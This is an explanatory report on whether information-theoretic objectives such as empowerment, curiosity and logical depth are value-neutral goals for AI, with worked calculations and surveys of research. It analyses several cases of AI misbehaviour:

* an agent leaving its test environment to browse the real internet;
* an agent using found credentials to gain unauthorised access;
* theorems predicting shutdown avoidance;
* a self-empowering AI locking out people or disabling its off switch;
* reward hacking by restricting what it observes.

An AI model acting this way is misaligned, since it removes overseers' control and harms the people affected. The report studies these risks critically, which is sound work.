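# Are Empowerment, Curiosity and Compression Progress Value-Neutral Goals for AI?

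## The proposals and what neutrality could mean

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs an objective, a quantity that its designers choose and that training is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning, the standard form of such training, the system (the "agent") acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Usually the reward stands for something a person wants, such as a won game or a safe landing. Some researchers have instead proposed objectives drawn from the mathematics of information and computation. An agent with such an objective would keep its options open (empowerment), seek out what it can learn (curiosity), find shorter summaries of its experience (compression progress) or produce organised structure (effective complexity, logical depth). These objectives are attractive for AI design because nobody has to write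 down contested human values first.

Vidal and Delahaye begin *Universal Ethics* with the observation that the ethical systems of different cultures are often incompatible, and that violence follows when people hold one of them dogmatically. A designer who built one such system into a powerful machine would be taking sides. Even if nobody opposed the designer, the goal could be badly written. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) warned that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in the goals of a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans in practically every field), or might bring about a world that looks desirable now but lacks something essential to human flourishing. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) writes in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that a function that scored every outcome would have to cover more than a googolplex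 of possible arrangements of particles. Most of them contain no stars, planets or people, and human experience offers no guide to how good they are.

Instead of specifying a goal, a designer can build an assistant that watches what a person does, infers their goal and helps them reach it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that this can fail if the person doesn't behave as the assistant's model predicts, or if the true goal is missing from the assistant's list of candidates. In their example, a robot operates four doors, A to D. If the person is heading for C and the robot guesses B, its help is useless. They propose that the robot instead open whichever doors give the person more places to go. These are B and C, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The robot doesn't need to guess the destination, but it does need some way to tell that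 C and D lead to the same place.

### The objectives

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, objected that designers had to invent and tweak a new utility function (a score for how good each situation is) for every case. They proposed one general function instead, empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into what its sensors later pick up. In a passage that Cannell (2022) quotes at length in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, they explain that sugar leaves a bacterium able to do more next, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), describes empowerment as a measure of "the options available and visible to the organism".

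In both papers the organism or robot measures its own control, but later proposals apply the measure to humans. Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for raising the empowerment of the human it assists, and Cannell proposed human empowerment as the goal for advanced AI in general. Cannell argues from instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Knowledge, health, wealth and influence help people get whatever they ultimately want, so on this argument an AI that supplied them would serve people without knowing what they want.

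Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. A curiosity reward favors observations that an agent predicts badly or is learning to predict better. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the reward is compression progress, the number of bits by which the agent has just shortened its description of its past experience. Schmidhuber says that many systems exist to solve problems somebody sets them, and that curiosity helps because an agent that explains the past better will usually predict the future better. He did not offer compression progress as a replacement for every other goal. The paper explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. Making curiosity the final goal of a powerful system is a much bigger step than using it to encourage exploration.

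Effective complexity and logical depth were first proposed as measures, not as goals for an agent. Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in the 1990s, is the length of the shortest description of a thing's regularities, excluding whatever is random in it. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, measures the computing time needed to produce a thing from a near-shortest description. In an abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett contrasts a perfect crystal and a gas, which are both intuitively trivial, with the human body and the digits of π, which contain evidence of a long causal history.

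Vidal and Delahaye based an ethic on logical depth, with three commands: preserve organised complexity, augment it, and promote whatever continues to increase it. They intend these to apply to any agent that makes valuations, including robots, software and extraterrestrials. In a 2018 preprint, Zenil also looks to the first principles of computation for a universal ethical framework for AI, but argues that AI should embrace only a framework that humans are willing to adopt.

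### Bits, entropy and description length

An intrinsic reward is a training signal that an agent computes from its own experience or its own model of the world, rather than from success at an externally assigned task. Curiosity and compression progress are the clearest examples. An agent that estimates empowerment with its own model and trains on the estimate also has an intrinsic reward, even if the empowerment is someone else's.

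The unit for most of these signals is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy is the average number of bits that someone lacks who does not yet know an outcome. If outcome $s$ has probability $p(s)$, the entropy is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle which one occurred. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action $A$ and a later state $S$,

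$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A),$$

the uncertainty about the state before you learn the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a panel has four buttons, a corridor has four doors, and a person presses each button equally often. If each button opens its own door, the press determines which door opens, and the mutual information between press and door is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Now suppose a fault makes buttons 1 and 2 each open door 1 or door 2 at random, and buttons 3 and 4 do the same with doors 3 and 4. All four doors still open equally often, so the entropy of the outcome is still 2 bits, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains after the press and the mutual information drops to 1 bit. If every button opens any of the four doors at random, the mutual information is zero. The entropy is the same in all three cases, even though in the last the person has no control over which door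 opens. Empowerment uses mutual information because it reflects this difference in control, and takes the largest value that any way of choosing actions could give.

Unlike entropy, which is defined over a set of possible outcomes with probabilities, description length is a property of a single object. If the object is written as a string of zeros and ones, its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A very short program can print a million zeros. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has no pattern to exploit, so it needs a program about as long as the record itself. A short program can also print the first million digits of π, but it takes a long time to run, which gives the digits a large logical depth. As Schmidhuber points out, no general method finds the shortest program for given data. A working system therefore measures length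 under a particular compressor, such as a neural network, and someone has to choose that compressor.

None of these quantities depends on what the information is about. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit whether it decides who washes the dishes or who goes to prison.

### Three senses of "value-neutral"

People who call such an objective neutral may be making any of three claims. Two of them correspond to the distinction between "value-free" and "value-neutral" that the political philosopher Ian Carter drew in 2015 for concepts such as freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), Carter explains that he had earlier conflated the two, using "value-neutral" for a measure that "value-free" describes better.

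*Ethical detachment in defining freedom* (van der Bijl, 2019) quotes a 2015 definition under which a concept is value-free if "the definiens contains no evaluative terms". The definiens is the part of a definition that states what the term means, so the test ignores the term itself. "Empowerment", "progress" and "organised" all sound like praise, but they pass if their definitions refer only to actions, states, bits and running times. Van der Bijl worries that the label "value-free" invites readers to think the concept itself is ethically neutral, when the test shows only that its definition contains no evaluative terms.

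A concept is value-neutral if using it does not imply that any one of "a set of contrasting substantive ethical points of view" is superior to the rest. Carter adds in Costella's interview that neutrality is always relative to the chosen set, and that its degree depends on the set's size. Carter does not believe that a concept could be neutral among all conceivable ethical views.

Examples from the philosophy of freedom show that a concept can be value-free without being value-neutral, and vice versa. Hillel Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action would make doing it impossible. This definition contains no evaluative terms, and van der Bijl treats Steiner's concept as value-free but not value-neutral. John Rawls's idea of justice as equal liberty is value-neutral but not value-free, since people with otherwise divergent ethical theories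 can share it even though its definition uses evaluative terms.

An AI objective is a harder case than a concept in a theory, because the AI works to bring about the outcomes that the objective ranks highest. So the second claim about an AI objective is that it is neutral between aims, meaning that it does not favour some people's aims or ways of life over others. As with Carter's notion, one has to ask which aims it is neutral between and how wide a range they cover. For example, an objective might treat the aims of a farmer and a violinist alike but still disfavour those of a monk.

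The third claim, which has no counterpart in Carter, is that the objective is safe to maximise, meaning that its highest-scoring outcomes are acceptable to the people affected. This is close to what AI researchers call outer alignment. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) explains outer alignment by imagining a model that really was trying to optimise the objective and asking "would we like that model?" A stricter definition, which *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* attributes to Hubinger, requires every model with an optimal score to be aligned with our goals. Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective at all. Both definitions of outer alignment also need to specify who "we" are, since an outcome that suits a system's owner may not suit other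 people it affects.

The goal "maximise the number of paperclips" is value-free, since it contains no evaluative word and a machine could do the counting. But it is not neutral between aims, because it favours people who want paperclips over everyone who has another use for the metal. It is also unsafe to maximise. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence with this goal turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change the goal. An ordinary paperclip factory is harmless, and the danger arises only when a very capable agent pushes the count as high as it can. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that an objective is safe to maximise.

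Proponents of the information-theoretic objectives make different claims. Du and colleagues write that their agents learn to assist "without any information or prior assumptions about the human's goals or intentions". This claim about what the assistant has to know comes closest to neutrality between aims. It is narrower than it may sound, because their full reward adds human empowerment to an ordinary reward for general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and the designer sets the weight of the empowerment term.

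Cannell goes further and claims that an AI can be safe without learning a detailed model of our values, since it only has to empower us. The premise is that nearly everyone would like more wealth, health and power, at least as options. Cannell qualifies this by setting aside "culture specific social stigmas", which is odd if the objective is to be neutral among cultures.

Vidal and Delahaye call logical depth "purely syntactic and mathematical", but a few pages later they say that its definition "embeds two core values": a preference for the shortest explanation, and the idea that a thing is worth more the longer it took to come about. Carter's terms show how both claims can be true. Besides the two notions above, Carter has a third, value-independence, which a definition has when one can justify it without appealing to ethics. Logical depth can be value-free even though Vidal and Delahaye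 chose it for what they think valuable, and Carter thinks it is acceptable to adopt a value-free concept for ethical reasons. But the choice then needs an ethical defence, which cannot come from the mathematics.

Tegmark doubts that any objective of this type is safe to maximise. He argues that only goals stated purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent, and that there is no reason to expect such a goal to ensure humanity's survival. For instance, a closed system left to itself evolves towards maximum entropy, which without gravity means a uniform, unchanging universe. His other candidates include causal entropy, a proxy for future opportunities that resembles empowerment, and the ability to predict the future, which is close to what curiosity trains. In his view, humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined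 physics problem, so a superintelligence with such a goal could score higher by eliminating us.

This argument is general and does not examine each quantity separately. It is strongest against objectives whose definitions leave people out, such as curiosity, compression progress and logical depth. Human empowerment is different because, as Cannell notes, it falls to zero when the person dies. An AI that maximised it would have a reason to keep that person alive, but the person might not be content with the resulting life.

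## How empowerment is computed, and agents that maximise their own

The information that a button press carries depends partly on the person's habits. Someone who always presses button 1 conveys nothing, even on a panel in perfect working order. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the best case. If $A_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ the state that follows the last of them, and $s$ the state in which the agent starts, then the empowerment of $s$ is

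$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:T}\mid s)} I(A_{1:T};\, S_T \mid s).$$

Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity. Claude Shannon devised it for noisy communication channels, where it is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably transmit information. In empowerment, the world is the channel, the agent's actions are the input, and its later sensor readings are the output.

The maximum is taken over probability distributions on action sequences. As Du and colleagues note, the maximising distribution is used only for the calculation and never to generate behaviour, so empowerment describes what an agent could do from a given situation, whether or not the agent does it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with a full tank, which has more empowerment than a car with an empty one because it can bring about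 more outcomes.

### From actions to bits

To compute the empowerment of a state, a designer lists the agent's actions, sets the horizon $T$ and chooses a state description, the features that determine whether two end states count as the same. The calculation also needs a model of the world, which gives the probability of each end state after each action sequence. A designer can write this model by hand for a small grid, but in larger worlds the agent usually has to learn it. The last step is to search for the action distribution that maximises the mutual information.

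In a world without randomness, the search reduces to counting distinct results. Four actions with four distinct results give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the actions lead to the same result, there are only three distinct results, and empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. An agent that chose all four actions equally often would convey only 1.5 bits, because the shared result would come up half the time. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to choose the two actions that share a result less often than the other two.

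Randomness lowers the figure quickly. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each misfires 10% of the time by producing the other's result. The best it can do is to use both equally often, which gives

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

An error rate of one in ten removes almost half the bit, because seeing the result no longer makes it certain which action produced it.

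When actions overlap and misfire in more complicated ways, the best distribution is hard to guess. For small problems, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities, say, and works out how far each action's outcomes differ from the average:

$$D(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}.$$

It then multiplies each action's probability by $2^{D(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability from redundant actions to distinctive ones. In the earlier example with four actions, 3 and 4 lead to the same result. On the first pass, actions 1 and 2 score 2 bits each, and actions 3 and 4 score 1 bit each. Multiplying the first pair's probabilities by 4 and the second pair's by 2, then rescaling, gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The three results are now equally likely and every action scores 1.58 bits, so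 the algorithm has found the capacity.

The problem is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the global one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) adds that each state's empowerment can be calculated without information from neighbouring states. But the model needs an entry for every possible sequence of actions, and an agent with 17 possible actions has about two trillion sequences of ten actions.

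The formula also assumes that the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions before it starts, which researchers call open-loop control. In a closed-loop version, which Philippe Capdepuy developed in 2011, the agent can react to what it observes on the way. The maximum then runs over policies, which are rules for choosing actions in response to observations. This is closer to what a trained agent can do, but there are many more policies than sequences.

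### Approximations and what they change

For anything much larger than a toy grid, researchers use substitutes for the exact capacity. The simplest is a count of distinct end states. In one of their grid worlds, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of this count. With enough samples, the result is correct for a deterministic world, but it is too high for a noisy one because it includes diversity that comes from chance. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) stresses that empowerment excludes this diversity. For the panel with random doors, the count-based method would give 2 bits instead of zero.

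Counting end states doesn't work when positions and speeds vary continuously, because almost every sample ends somewhere slightly different. For their experiment with human users, Du and colleagues instead measured the variance of the end states, assuming that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. Variance is quick to compute, but it measures how far apart the end states are, while empowerment measures how many of them the agent can tell apart and choose between. Two end points 10 metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres and an empowerment of 1 bit. Ten end points spaced 10 centimetres apart have a variance below 0.1 square metres and an empowerment of 3.3 bits. The two measures can therefore rank situations in opposite orders. On a simulated pendulum, however, Du and colleagues found that both peak at the same place.

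In continuous worlds, exact capacity can be infinite. For example, an agent that could place a ball and read its position with unlimited precision would have infinite empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) keeps empowerment finite by rounding observations to a set resolution or assuming a certain amount of sensor noise, but someone has to choose that resolution or noise level.

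Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, brought neural networks to the problem. Their method trains a decoder $q$ that looks at the start and end states and guesses which actions the agent took. For any decoder, however bad,

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S', s)\right].$$

If an agent chooses among four sequences with equal probability and the decoder always gives the right one a probability of one half, the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The true value is at least that high, although estimates from finite samples can err in either direction. An agent that trains on this bound will undervalue places where it has a lot of control but its decoder is still poor.

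*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the information that actions carry into later states under the behaviour that actually occurs. This is much easier to estimate because it only requires recordings of that behaviour. The paper also replaces the fixed horizon with a random one that gives nearer states more weight. But effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so a person who presses button 1 every morning because they want door 1 has an effective empowerment of zero, even though the panel gives them 2 bits of empowerment.

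All these figures also depend on whose model of the world is used to compute them. *Active Inference* (2026) uses the term "subjective empowerment" for the control an agent believes it has. An agent that wrongly thinks a disconnected button works will assign itself control it doesn't have.

By the time an agent can score a single state, its designer has therefore made several choices that the mathematics leaves open:

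- The designer decides which actions count, and whether the agent fixes them in advance or reacts along the way.
- The horizon can change the verdict completely. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe an environment in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. A bus that can drive from its depot to any of eight villages, but has to return on the next move, behaves in this way. At the depot it has 3 bits of empowerment at one step, none at two and 3 again at three.
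- The state description and its resolution determine which differences matter. Influence that the agent cannot observe adds nothing, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes, so a fire that it starts out of range of its sensors doesn't register.
- The designer chooses between possible and actual influence, and then chooses an estimator, with the errors that come with it.

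### Agents that maximise their own empowerment

An agent can use the empowerment of each state as its reward and move towards the states that score highest. In a deterministic world, these are the states from which it can reach the most future states within the horizon, as *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains. The highest-scoring states therefore depend on the horizon as well as the environment. Suppose the agent is on an empty five-by-five grid and can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put at each step. Over two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the centre (3.7 bits) and 6 from a corner (2.6 bits), so it goes to the centre. Over one step, the nine cells away from the walls tie for the highest score. Over eight steps, it can reach the whole grid from any cell, so every cell scores the same and it has no reason to move.

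The agent also has no particular reason to explore, unlike the curious agents discussed later in this report. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states.

The classic continuous example is a pendulum with a weak motor. When the pendulum hangs down, the motor can move it to only a few nearby states, but when it is upright, small pushes can lead to very different states. Empowerment is therefore highest in the upright position, so an agent that maximises it swings the pendulum up and balances it, even though balancing was never specified as a goal. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) extended the idea to agents that rearrange their surroundings to gain more control over them.

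For about a decade, attempts to scale up empowerment methods had little success. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changed that by borrowing from methods that teach an agent many different skills without giving it a task. A classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from where the agent started and where it is later. The better it predicts, the more distinct futures the agent can choose between, so its performance gives a lower bound on empowerment. A second policy learns to reach places where this bound is high. In each episode, the agent first follows that policy and then carries out a skill from wherever it has arrived, which Ji and colleagues describe as gathering power and then spending it.

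They tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. After a billion steps of training, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method based on intrinsic rewards. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also killed or avoided zombies and skeletons, and early in training it walled itself in with plants and tables when enemies came.

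The designers' choices largely shaped this behaviour. They counted only differences in the agent's inventory, because counting differences in health might have led it to learn skills that lower its health. It isn't surprising, then, that the agent collected items. Its survival is better evidence of a general tendency. A dead agent can't control anything, and this one stayed alive even though health was not in the state description.

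The designer's choice of state description also affected what a simulated four-legged robot did. The robot walked to the middle of the arena when the description included all 42 of its variables, among them the positions of its joints and of a ball. When the description included only the ball's position, the robot walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. With large descriptions, one variant of the method scored well without doing anything interesting, because it produced tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart.

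### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Researchers have also studied the empowerment of language-model agents, which act by writing text and calling software tools, though so far they have mainly measured it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate effective empowerment from records of such agents' behaviour. Their program, EELMA, converts each observation into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. It then compares how well one can predict later observations with and without knowing the action. In two text games where they could compute the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

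Song and colleagues expected empowerment to track general ability, because if goals are spread evenly over the states of the world, an agent with more influence over where it ends up should reach more of them on average. Their results mostly supported this. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in one game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the other. In three of four groups of web-browsing tasks, effective empowerment rose and fell with reward.

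One exception was a model that scored well while failing its tasks, because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment and browsed the real internet. Another came from a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed. The smallest models invented many different invalid commands, and the varied error messages they got back counted as influence.

The case closest to power-seeking involved a password. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find the credentials on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits of estimated empowerment, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) Song and colleagues suggest using such peaks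 to detect agents gaining access they shouldn't have. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would be rewarded for the same peak, whether or not anyone had authorised the login.

### Control and responsiveness

Abel and colleagues compare empowerment with plasticity, the degree to which an agent's observations influence its actions. Their definitions treat agent and environment symmetrically, since each sends signals to the other. They prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, then Alice's control over the game is the same thing as Bob's responsiveness to her. With more chips, she can make more bets and influence his actions more.

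They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period cannot add up to more than a fixed limit, which depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light flickers at random, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the light gives the mouse no new information.

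An agent at the limit of its empowerment would therefore not respond to anything it observed, including an instruction to stop. Abel and colleagues think the trade-off is present everywhere to some extent, but a bound like this forces only agents close to it to choose. They also note that an agent can alternate between periods of control and periods of learning.

### Do agents with other goals keep their options open?

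The agents above preserve options because their reward is a count of options. Turner and colleagues asked whether agents with quite different rewards would do it too. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward $R(s)$ in each. They define the POWER of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

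$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent could collect from $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay in one state, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

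The main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning most of the versions produced by taking any one reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. If one action leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of everything another action offers, then, under conditions on how the two sets connect, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, in room A or in room B, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is best in only two of the six possible assignments. With a thousand rooms, it would be best in one of every 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, just as a Pac-Man player would do better by staying alive under almost any scoring rule.

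The proofs assume a finite world that the agent observes completely, an optimal policy, and symmetries between parts of the world. Turner and colleagues say that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Later theorems, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions, cover some suboptimal policies and some agents with learned goals.

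Even within the model, more POWER isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, going north keeps three end states available, and going north-east leads more directly to two of them. North has the higher POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But north-east is optimal for two-thirds of random rewards, because going north is a detour unless the third end state is the best.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue power, let alone do whatever it takes to get it. Money would be useful to most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others, fairness and the law.

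Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is true and gives designers an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, and counting them is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad's final objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them is weak evidence of how it will behave. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and don't pick them at random, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

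This objection weakens the theorems as a forecast, because training doesn't pick goals at random, but a more modest version of the basic thesis survives. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney still finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but shows that this usefulness doesn't determine how an agent would rank all its options. On Tarsney's account, the thesis is more likely to predict what agents will do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

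### When the AI holds the objective for itself

Most of this dispute is about how an agent with some other goal would come to seek power. If designers make an agent's own empowerment its goal, they build in power-seeking directly, so nobody has to infer it from another goal. The agent has no separate concern for other people, fairness or the law to restrain it unless the designers add one to the reward.

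An AI that maximises its own empowerment gains options for itself that are useful for almost anything it might later be asked to do or come to want. In that sense the objective is fairly neutral among the AI's possible aims. But it isn't neutral between the AI and the people around it, because those people count as part of the AI's surroundings in the calculation, and the score depends on how far the AI's actions determine what happens there.

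Suppose an AI and a person share control of the corridor with four doors. Each picks a door, and a fair coin toss decides whose pick opens. If the person is equally likely to want any of the doors, the AI's pick opens with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. The AI's empowerment is then about 0.45 bits, with the person's choices counted as noise. If the AI locks the person out of the control room, its empowerment rises to 2 bits and the person's falls to zero. An AI that maximises its own empowerment therefore has a reason to lock the person out, even if it doesn't dislike them or care which door opens.

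The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. If a supervisor shuts the AI down at random half the time before it can act, its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1, so disabling the switch would raise its empowerment by 1 bit.

What the AI pursues could also depend on how its states are described. Dreamland, which Thorstad presents as a problem for the theorems, is a real possibility for an agent that scores itself by the number of futures it can choose between. If states inside a simulation count as much as states outside it, complete control of a big enough simulation could score higher than running a country. The AI would still have reason to protect the computers and power supply that keep the simulation going.

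A self-empowering AI could also score higher with people than without them, because a person who carries out its requests extends what it can do. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, argues that disempowering humans could close off an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. But by Abel and colleagues' identity, when the environment is a person, the AI's empowerment is that person's responsiveness to it. Its score therefore rises when people reliably follow its signals and falls when they make up their own minds.

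## How outcomes are described, counted and weighted

Designers who want an AI to empower a person rather than itself still have to choose a state description, and that choice can determine what the person gets. Suppose an assistant can give someone either a key that opens four rooms or a remote control with 64 channels. If the state description records the person's location and what is on the screen, the key provides $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment and the remote provides $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, so the assistant hands over the remote. If the description leaves out the screen, all 64 channels lead to the same state, so the remote provides 0 bits and the assistant hands over the key.

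Changing the description changes these values. If the designer groups the channels into news, sport, films and music, the remote's value falls to 2 bits, the same as the key's. If each room contains 32 books and the description records which one the person is reading, the key leads to 4 × 32 = 128 outcomes and is worth 7 bits, compared with the remote's 6. None of these descriptions contains an evaluative word, but a designer who picks one has decided which differences matter to the user. Someone who can't get out of bed may care about the channels but not the rooms.

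### Merging, splitting and rescaling

Mutual information depends on which outcomes count as different, but not on what they are called. If a function $f$ gives each state a new label, then

$$I(A; f(S)) \le I(A; S),$$

and the two sides are equal whenever every state gets a label of its own. Empowerment follows the same rule. Renumbering the channels changes nothing, and neither does swapping the labels "at home" and "in prison". Four doors that lead to a kitchen, a study, a bedroom and a garden are worth 2 bits, and so are four doors that lead to four prison cells.

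Merging outcomes can lower measured empowerment and splitting them can raise it, but only if the person's actions affect which of those outcomes occurs. If one channel shows random static, listing every pattern of static separately adds nothing, because the viewer can't choose the pattern. But if the remote also has 50 volume levels, including volume in the description raises the remote's value from 6 bits to 11.6, even for a viewer who never changes the volume. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to supply fine distinctions that are easy to control, whether or not anybody cares about them. The four-legged robot that Ji and colleagues trained similarly scored well by making tiny movements of its own body.

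The variance that Du and colleagues used as a substitute for empowerment also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose an assistant can either clear a corridor, so that a person can reach two spots 2 metres apart, or hand over a thermostat with two settings 4 degrees apart. If the person uses both spots or both settings equally often, the variance is 1 square metre for the corridor and 4 square degrees for the thermostat, so an assistant that compares the two numbers hands over the thermostat. If the designer records distance in centimetres, the corridor's variance becomes 10,000 and the assistant clears the corridor instead. Empowerment measured in bits is 1 for either option, whichever units the designer uses.

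When the state description comes from the AI's own observations, the AI may be able to change it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant that can restrict what it observes might exploit this to score well without helping, which is known as reward hacking. This could happen because effective empowerment measures how much information an action gives about the future beyond what the current state already gives. Suppose a person walks left when a lamp is green and right when it is red, and each colour is equally likely. An assistant that can see the lamp can predict the walk, so the person's action carries no new information. If the assistant turns its camera away from the lamp, the same action carries 1 bit, although the person has gained nothing.

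### How far ahead to look

The horizon, like the state description, can reverse a ranking. Suppose an assistant can arrange either a job or a training course for a school-leaver. The job lets them work in any of eight shops from the first year. The course has a fixed timetable for three years and then qualifies them for any of 32 posts. With a one-year horizon, the job scores 3 bits and the course scores 0. With a four-year horizon, the job still scores 3 bits, but the course scores 5. If the school-leaver can also start the course later, both choices can lead to the same outcomes over a long enough horizon, and the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

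People disagree about this trade-off between freedom now and freedom later. A parent may want the assistant to use a longer horizon than the teenager wants, and information theory does not determine which horizon is right.

With a random horizon, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the designer still has to choose $\gamma$, which here sets how much later states count. The average look-ahead is about ten steps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about a hundred with $\gamma = 0.99$. The designer also has to decide whether a step lasts a second or a day.

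### Counting options

Economists and philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms. As Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates them, they are:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
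- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, never changes how the two sets compare.

Together, these axioms imply that only the number of options matters, though each sounds harmless on its own. Take a choice between tea and coffee and a choice between milk and juice. By the first axiom, tea alone offers as much freedom as milk alone. If coffee is added to both, the third axiom makes "tea or coffee" equal to "milk or coffee". Coffee alone also equals juice alone, and adding milk to both makes "milk or coffee" equal to "milk or juice". So "tea or coffee" offers as much freedom as "milk or juice", and the same steps work for any two sets of equal size. The second and third axioms then rank every larger set above every smaller one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of judging freedom "naive".

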